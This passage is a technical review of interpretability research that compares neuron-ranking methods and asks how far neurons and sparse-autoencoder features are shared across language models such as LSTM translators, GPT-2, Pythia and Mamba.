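| Linear classifier, L1 only | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Linear classifier, L2 only | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Match between a neuron's most active words and the tagged words | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Linguistic correlation analysis, in the second row, comes just behind Probeless. The two methods shared up to 66% of their top neurons, even though linguistic correlation analysis trains a classifier and Probeless only subtracts averages. The NeuronVote score for linguistic correlation analysis fell from 0.544 in BERT's sixth layer to 0.391 in its last, while the score for Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to strong correlations between its neurons.

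Agreement between methods is some evidence that a ranking is correct, but not proof. Fan and colleagues warn that methods which always give similar lists can lower the score of a new method that differs from them. Their own comparison comes close to this problem, since three of the six methods are the same linear classifier with different penalties.

A good ranking can also get a low score. The Gaussian search evaluates neurons as a set, so after choosing one neuron it tends to skip near copies, which add little. Methods that score each neuron separately would choose both the neuron and its copy. The Gaussian ranking can therefore differ from the others and still provide very good small sets for a probe, as Antverg and Belinkov found.

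All six methods use only activations and labels, so they can all give a high rank to a neuron that tracks tense closely, even if later layers don't use it. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that the model uses a neuron. Sajjad and colleagues note that there is no benchmark of neurons with known roles, and that researchers tend to evaluate a ranking with a method similar to the one that produced it.

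### What carries over to the LSTM models

The objection about probes applies to the LSTM results. Dalvi and colleagues used linear classifiers both to rank neurons and to test the ranking, without a random set or a control task. Hewitt and Liang's results come from ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, so memorisation is clearly possible with recurrent models too. The gap between top and bottom neurons is still meaningful, because it compares two sets with the same kind of probe. Comparisons of accuracy between tag sets or models are less reliable.

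Dalvi and colleagues' erasure test partly answers the objection that the model may not use the neurons a classifier ranks highest. It suggests that the decoder needs at least some of them, but perhaps not for the property that the classifier predicted. Bau and colleagues' tense experiment tested a specific property, but they chose the neuron by how well it predicted tense on its own, not by a classifier's weights. Neither paper reports changing the activations of the top neurons from linguistic correlation analysis and counting how often the intended property changes.

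The number of neurons that researchers can safely zero in one model doesn't carry over to another. Zeroing 400 of 768 neurons in one layer of multilingual BERT often changed nothing, while zeroing 50 of 500 in the LSTM encoder lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points. BERT had an easier task, because the word it had to predict was in its input. Antverg and Belinkov also left the neurons unchanged for words without the attribute, and BERT's later layers could draw on those words. In the LSTM encoder, Bau and colleagues zeroed the neurons for every source word, just before the decoder used their values.

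It is also unclear which ranking would work best in an LSTM. The results for XLM-R differ from those for multilingual BERT, and Fan and colleagues used penalties of 0.01, a thousand times the values in the 2018 experiments. LSTM activations all lie between −1 and 1, which might bring the rankings closer together. No neuron can have a gap above 2, or reach the top of the Probeless ranking just because its values are on a much larger scale, as neuron 1 does in the example.

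## Measuring how far neurons are shared between models

The cross-model rankings are based on the assumption that separately trained models develop some of the same neurons. Bau and colleagues' erasure results support this assumption, but they don't show how many neurons the models share, or how high the correlations would be if the models shared none. Researchers have since measured both in language models.

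### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they called speculative, about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of meaningful features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, small subnetworks that a person can understand. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

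Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image networks. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, had formed in several architectures and in networks trained on different photo datasets. They called this evidence anecdotal. They thought that what kind of research makes sense depends on whether universality holds. If it does, researchers could build a catalogue of features that applies to every new model, like a periodic table. If it doesn't, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

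Olah and colleagues cite earlier work on universality, namely Li and colleagues' work on matching neurons and Raghu and colleagues' SVCCA, but not the translation papers. They explain that correlation is weak evidence for universality because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated and still be different features. They would prefer to establish what several features do, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

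In 2018, Bau and colleagues hypothesized that translation models share important neurons. Their hypothesis is narrower than Olah and colleagues' because it covers only translation models and leaves out circuits. But they also proposed that the neurons models share are the ones that matter most, which Olah and colleagues don't claim.

The translation researchers had a search method and the erasure results, but no baseline and no threshold for counting a neuron as shared. Their ranking alone can't show how many neurons the models share, because a ranking of 500 neurons has a top 50 whether the models share ten or 400. They also didn't compare the weights into and out of the matching neurons, so their results don't show whether the models share circuits.

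### Counting shared neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* supplied a baseline and a count of shared neurons. Lead author Wes Gurnee and his colleagues name the translation work among their inspirations. They compared five GPT-2 models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random seeds. These conditions favor finding shared neurons, so the result is a rough upper limit for models that differ more.

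A neuron here is a unit in one of the Transformer's feed-forward layers. It computes a weighted sum of the model's current state and passes the result through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and sets large negative ones to nearly zero. GPT-2 medium has 24 such layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total.

Gurnee and colleagues correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Storing that many activations would take tens of terabytes per model, so they kept only the running totals needed to calculate the correlations: the sum of each neuron's activations, the sum of their squares, and the sum of the products for each pair of neurons.

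They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation by comparing its activations $x_i$ with those in the four other models:

$$\text{excess}(x_i) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{4} \left[ \max_{j} \rho(x_i, x_j^{m}) - \max_{j} \rho(x_i, \tilde{x}_j^{m}) \right]$$

Here $x_j^m$ is neuron $j$ in model $m$. The researchers also multiply each layer's activations in model $m$ by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, so each resulting "neuron" $\tilde{x}_j^m$ is a random mixture of the layer's original neurons. The first maximum is the scored neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, as in MaxCorr but with the sign kept. The second is its highest correlation with any of the mixtures.

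The rotation shows whether a high correlation comes from shared individual neurons or only from a shared subspace. A rotated layer contains the same information as the original and has the same number of candidates, but its individual neurons no longer have any special role. If two models share only a subspace, a neuron's best match should be about as good after the rotation as before. In the earlier example, where every neuron was a random mixture of the same 20 signals, the best match would be about 0.75 in both cases, so the excess would be close to zero.

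Here are two invented neurons, with averages over the four other models:

| | Best match | Best match after rotation | Excess correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Neuron 2 has better matches, but most of its score would remain even if the other models had no matching neuron. Neuron 1's matches are more specific to it. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so only neuron 1 qualifies. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose this threshold.

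The subtraction can also exclude neurons that the models do share. A neuron whose correlation after rotation is above 0.5 can't qualify, even if every other model has a perfect copy of it. This could rule out many position neurons in the LSTM encoders. If position made up a fifth of a layer's variance, the best of 500 random mixtures would typically have a correlation of about 0.8 with position, so a perfectly matched position neuron would score only about 0.2.

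The universal neurons turned out to be a small minority:

| Model | Neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.2% | 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.3% | 1,253 (exact) |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.3% | 460 |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they regard the question as open. Size can't fully explain the differences in share, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but the same share of universal ones as GPT-2 medium. The two GPT-2 models also have similar numbers of universal neurons, although GPT-2 medium has more than twice as many neurons in total.

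They conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. A cross-model ranking can still be useful as long as the shared neurons are a good place to start.

### What the universal neurons respond to

To interpret these neurons, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test divides the tokens into two groups, such as plural and not plural, and calculates the explained variance, as Bau and colleagues did for position and word identity. Most of the neurons they could classify fall into a few families:

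| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Not reported |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Position in the text | Mostly the first three layers |
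| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the model |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Japan or medical text | Not reported |

Many of these properties also appear in the catalogue of LSTM neurons, including position, word identity and plural nouns. But the LSTM encoders tended to spread word identity over several neurons, whereas unigram neurons are the most common family in GPT-2 medium. This may be because GPT-2 medium has almost 200 times as many neurons, enough for some to represent a single word each.

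A model can have several neurons for the same feature. Gurnee and colleagues found many near duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, so the 1,253 universal neurons represent fewer than 1,253 features. Very few of the duplicates have almost identical weights. They may respond differently to rarer inputs, or the model may combine several noisy detectors for reliability.

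Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, while other neurons' activations are roughly normally distributed. The researchers interpret the first pattern as a sign that a neuron has a single meaning. But the baseline may contribute to this difference. A random mixture of thousands of neurons is also roughly normally distributed, so it can't correlate well with a neuron that is almost always off. Such neurons therefore have a lower baseline and a higher excess correlation.

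The researchers also looked at how neurons affect the output, which is closer to the evidence that Olah and colleagues had asked for. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the probability of a particular set of next tokens. One neuron, for example, raises the probability of years between 1700 and 2050. A few neurons in the final layers seem to control how certain the prediction is. When the researchers fixed one of these at a high value, the probabilities of the candidate tokens became more even, but their order barely changed.

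### Why the best and worst matches differ so little

Gurnee and colleagues correlated each neuron in GPT-2 medium with its best match in each of several other models. The highest and lowest of these correlations, which correspond to MaxCorr and MinCorr, differed by an average of only 0.049, or 0.105 for universal neurons. The difference can be much larger in the translation models. The tense neuron has a MaxCorr of 0.69 and a MinCorr of 0.03, and the MaxCorr and MinCorr rankings of one English-Spanish model share only four of their top ten neurons.

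The main reason is probably that the GPT-2 models all do the same task with the same data, so a neuron that is useful to one should be useful to the others. The translation models have different target languages, and the tense neuron's lowest score comes from the auto-encoders, which don't translate. But that neuron's matches also vary between models with the same target language, so differences between training runs or training data matter too.

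The gap between the best and worst match also tends to grow with the number of models compared. Bau and colleagues took the best and worst of 17 matches, and Gurnee and colleagues took the best and worst of four. If matches varied randomly in both studies, following normal distributions with the same spread, the expected gap would be about 1.7 times as large with 17 matches as with four.

Another reason is that most GPT-2 neurons have no real counterpart in any other model. Their best match in each model is just the highest of 98,304 mostly unrelated correlations, and the highest of so many will be similar from one model to the next. This would explain why the average gap is twice as large for universal neurons, whose best correlation drops when a model lacks a counterpart.

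Finally, a small difference in correlation, such as 0.049, can mean a large difference in rank. If the scores of 500 neurons were spread evenly over a range of 0.5, a change of 0.05 would move a neuron by 50 places. The GPT-2 rankings might therefore disagree more than one would expect from the small average.

### When universal neurons appear, and what erasing them does

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) follows five GPT-2 small models through training. It uses 5 million tokens to calculate the excess correlation for one pair of models at a time, without averaging over the four other models. The table gives the percentage of universal neurons at three thresholds.

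| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of the universal neurons were already present a quarter of the way through training. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their share grew by only a fifth over the next 200,000 steps. The study has no earlier checkpoint, so it can't show when they first appeared. The threshold affects this share far more than the amount of training does. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the final share by almost four-fifths.

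Individual neurons were also fairly stable. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and the figure was above 90% in the last two layers. This fits the finding that a ranking of LSTM neurons based on checkpoints from one training run largely agrees with one based on different models. But if only 80% persisted between the first two checkpoints, about a third of the universal neurons at the second would be new.

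Nandan and colleagues then set neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the next token stay the same. Erasing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. They report that erasing all the other neurons changed very little.

The last result is hard to believe if taken literally. The other neurons make up about 94% of the total, or roughly 34,800 of 36,864. If removing all of them did little harm, GPT-2 small would need only about 2,100 feed-forward neurons, a seventeenth of what it has. Even in the LSTM encoder, erasing the bottom 10% of the neurons lowered the BLEU score by 2 to 3 points.

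The researchers erased neurons by setting them to zero, which makes the result even more surprising. Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens, so this usually changes them very little. The other neurons are active more often, so zeroing them should disturb the model more.

The researchers may have erased only a sample of the other neurons, which could explain the result. They call these neurons a control when describing their method, and a control group would normally be the same size as the universal group. Erasing 2,100 ordinary neurons could well do little damage, and the result would then resemble the erasure curves for the translation models. But in their results section they describe erasing all of the other neurons, without giving the number. An error in the code could also explain the result.

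The experiment is good evidence that universal neurons matter more than ordinary ones only if the comparison group was the same size. Otherwise, we don't know how much damage erasing any 2,100 neurons would do. Repeating the experiment with several random samples of 2,100 neurons from the same layers would settle this.

### Image networks with almost no matching neurons

Some research on image networks suggests that even similar models share almost nothing at the level of neurons. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared networks of the same design, VGG or ResNet, that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for matching groups of neurons, of any size, in the same layer.

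Their definition treats a neuron as the vector $z$ of its activations over all the test images. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ can approximate every neuron in $X$, and the reverse. The error must be at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the neuron's own length:

$$\text{dist}\big(z_x, \text{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\, \lVert z_x \rVert \;\text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad \text{dist}\big(z_y, \text{span}(z_X)\big) \le \epsilon\, \lVert z_y \rVert \;\text{ for all } y \in Y$$

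To find the largest match, the researchers start with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly remove any that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't approximate, until there are none left to remove. They measure similarity as the share of neurons left. They also search for the smallest matches, those that don't break down into smaller ones. Many one-to-one matches would mean that the networks share individual neurons.

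In most convolutional layers the similarity was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and the output were sometimes more similar, which the researchers attribute to the networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same labels. Even in those layers, almost no single neurons or small groups of neurons matched.

This test is stricter than correlation. Two single neurons match only if the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors is at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 needs an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.6, which allows an error 60% as large as the neuron's activation vector. Repeatedly removing neurons also makes the test stricter, because each removal leaves fewer neurons to approximate those in the other model.

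Wang, Hu and colleagues ask whether the networks learn different things or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. The GPT-2 results suggest that both are partly true. Most GPT-2 neurons also have no close counterpart in other models, even by a more lenient test, but a small share do, and these are easier to interpret than the rest. A measure of how similar two whole layers are could easily miss them.

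### From neurons to features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is unlikely to have a counterpart in another model, because that model would have to combine the same things in one neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another model may well represent all four, but probably not in a single neuron. Researchers have therefore tried to separate these meanings before matching them across models.

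Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Brinkmann and colleagues used to edit grammatical properties. It approximates an activation vector $x$ by a sum of a few learned features, usually chosen from many more features than there are neurons:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers can correlate these activations across models as they would with neurons.

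Bricken and colleagues measured this in two small one-layer Transformers trained from different random seeds. A feature's best match in the other model had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Each feature was matched against at least 4,096 candidates, depending on the second autoencoder's size, and each neuron against only 512, so the comparison may favor features slightly.

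The researchers also checked whether features with similar activations have similar effects on the output. They usually did when the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, which partly answers the worry that correlated features may really be different. Counting effects on every possible token could be misleading. One pair of features had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the next token were negatively correlated. Both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both strongly raise the probability of the full stop that follows. The negative correlation came from tiny effects on thousands of tokens that were implausible anyway.

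### Transformers and Mambas

The smallest possible difference between two models is their random seed. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two models with quite different designs, the Transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Mamba models carry a state from token to token and have components that resemble the gates of an LSTM. The researchers cite the LSTM work as a precedent for their matching method, which is MaxCorr without the absolute value.

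They also measured how much of any mismatch comes from the autoencoders themselves. The table gives the average best correlation for each comparison.

| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| **Features** | |
| Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia models with different random seeds | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and a random autoencoder | Below 0.2 |
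| **Neurons** | |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.291 |
| Random baseline | 0.078 |

The first row is a practical ceiling, because even on a single model, a second autoencoder doesn't recover exactly the same features. Changing the model's random seed lowers the average by another 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.044 more. Most of the gap from a perfect match is therefore not due to the difference between Transformers and Mambas.

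The low neuron score is hard to interpret because Mamba has no direct equivalent of a Transformer's feed-forward neurons, so Wang, Ge and colleagues used the closest activations. The score could mean that the two architectures' neurons represent information differently, or only that the researchers compared different kinds of component.

Matching features also occur at similar relative depths. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and a Pythia feature's best match is usually about twice as many layers into Mamba. In the pairs the researchers inspected, simple features tended to match better than complex ones. For example, a feature for the phrase "more or less" has a close counterpart, but one for titles of hymns, treatises and similar works does not.

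The study also provides some of the evidence about circuits that the LSTM work lacked. Language models often continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, and researchers call the components responsible an induction circuit. Mamba's induction circuit is similar in structure to the Transformer's, except that Mamba often stores information about a token one position late, when it processes the following token.

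### Matching only some of the features

High averages can hide many features that have no counterpart. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that match individually are also arranged the same way in different models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, their counterparts would also point in similar directions in a model with the same arrangement.

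They paired features by their activations, then used SVCCA to measure how similarly the paired features' directions are arranged in the two models, regardless of how either model's space is rotated. The score was 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and one of Gemma-2 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random.

But this holds only for the pairs that Lan and colleagues kept after filtering. They removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most active tokens had nothing in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, but in a comparison of two Llama models only 7% did, with a score of 0.3. They conclude that models share parts of their feature spaces and that many features are specific to one autoencoder.

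Some features may have gone unmatched because the sample was small. The Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would appear only two or three times, too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Gurnee and colleagues used more than 4,000 times as many tokens.

### One set of features for several models

Another limitation of matching after training is that both models must divide text into the same tokens. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *SharedSAE* by aligning stretches of text that are the same in every model. They trained a single autoencoder on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own directions for reading and writing the features, but each feature should mean the same thing in all four models.

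The shared features explain 96.6% as much of the variance in the models' activations as separately trained autoencoders do. Their activations are also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features matched after separate training. This suggests that matching features after training misses some of what the models have in common, because each autoencoder divides the same information into features differently.

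Training rewards the autoencoder for using one model's feature activations to reconstruct another model's activations. This favors features that agree across models, so the higher correlation does not measure how similar the models are. Ognev and colleagues accept that this training objective could raise some of their scores, and they claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for these models. In their main test, they select each model's features without using the other models, which at least rules out agreement that comes from selecting them jointly.

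### The same features up to a rotation?

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked a basic difference between models. McCann took an autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70m model and applied it to eight others that differed only in their random seeds. In most layers it did worse than predicting the average activation, so the explained variance was negative. But when the other model's activations were suitably rotated, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

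These rotations looked random by several statistical tests. This makes sense for the part of a Transformer that McCann studied, the running state that each layer reads from and adds to. The layers read this state through matrices, so rotating the matrices can cancel out a rotation of the state, and training does little to favor one orientation. A rotation of feed-forward neurons or LSTM gates can't be cancelled out this way because they process each number separately, so McCann's finding doesn't show that neurons are arbitrary.

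The objection also doesn't affect matches based on activation correlation. Rotating a model's state, along with the autoencoder that reads it, changes the direction of every feature but not the tokens on which the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues compared activations, as did Wang, Ge and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues used measures that rotation doesn't change. The objection does apply when someone compares the directions themselves, or takes a direction that changes one model's behavior and adds it to another model without rotating it first.

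As evidence for matching features, McCann's post reports that a feature's direction in one Pythia model has an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with the closest direction in another, before any rotation. If the two spaces differed by a random rotation, the closest of several thousand directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, in which case the high cosines would be weak evidence that the models themselves have matching features.

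The good reconstruction after rotation is also weak evidence that the features match. In a control experiment, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations had reconstruction scores between 0.94 and 0.98. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well when only the mean and covariance are right, and the rotation may do no more than restore those. McCann could test whether the features themselves match by checking whether each one is active on the same tokens in both models after the rotation.
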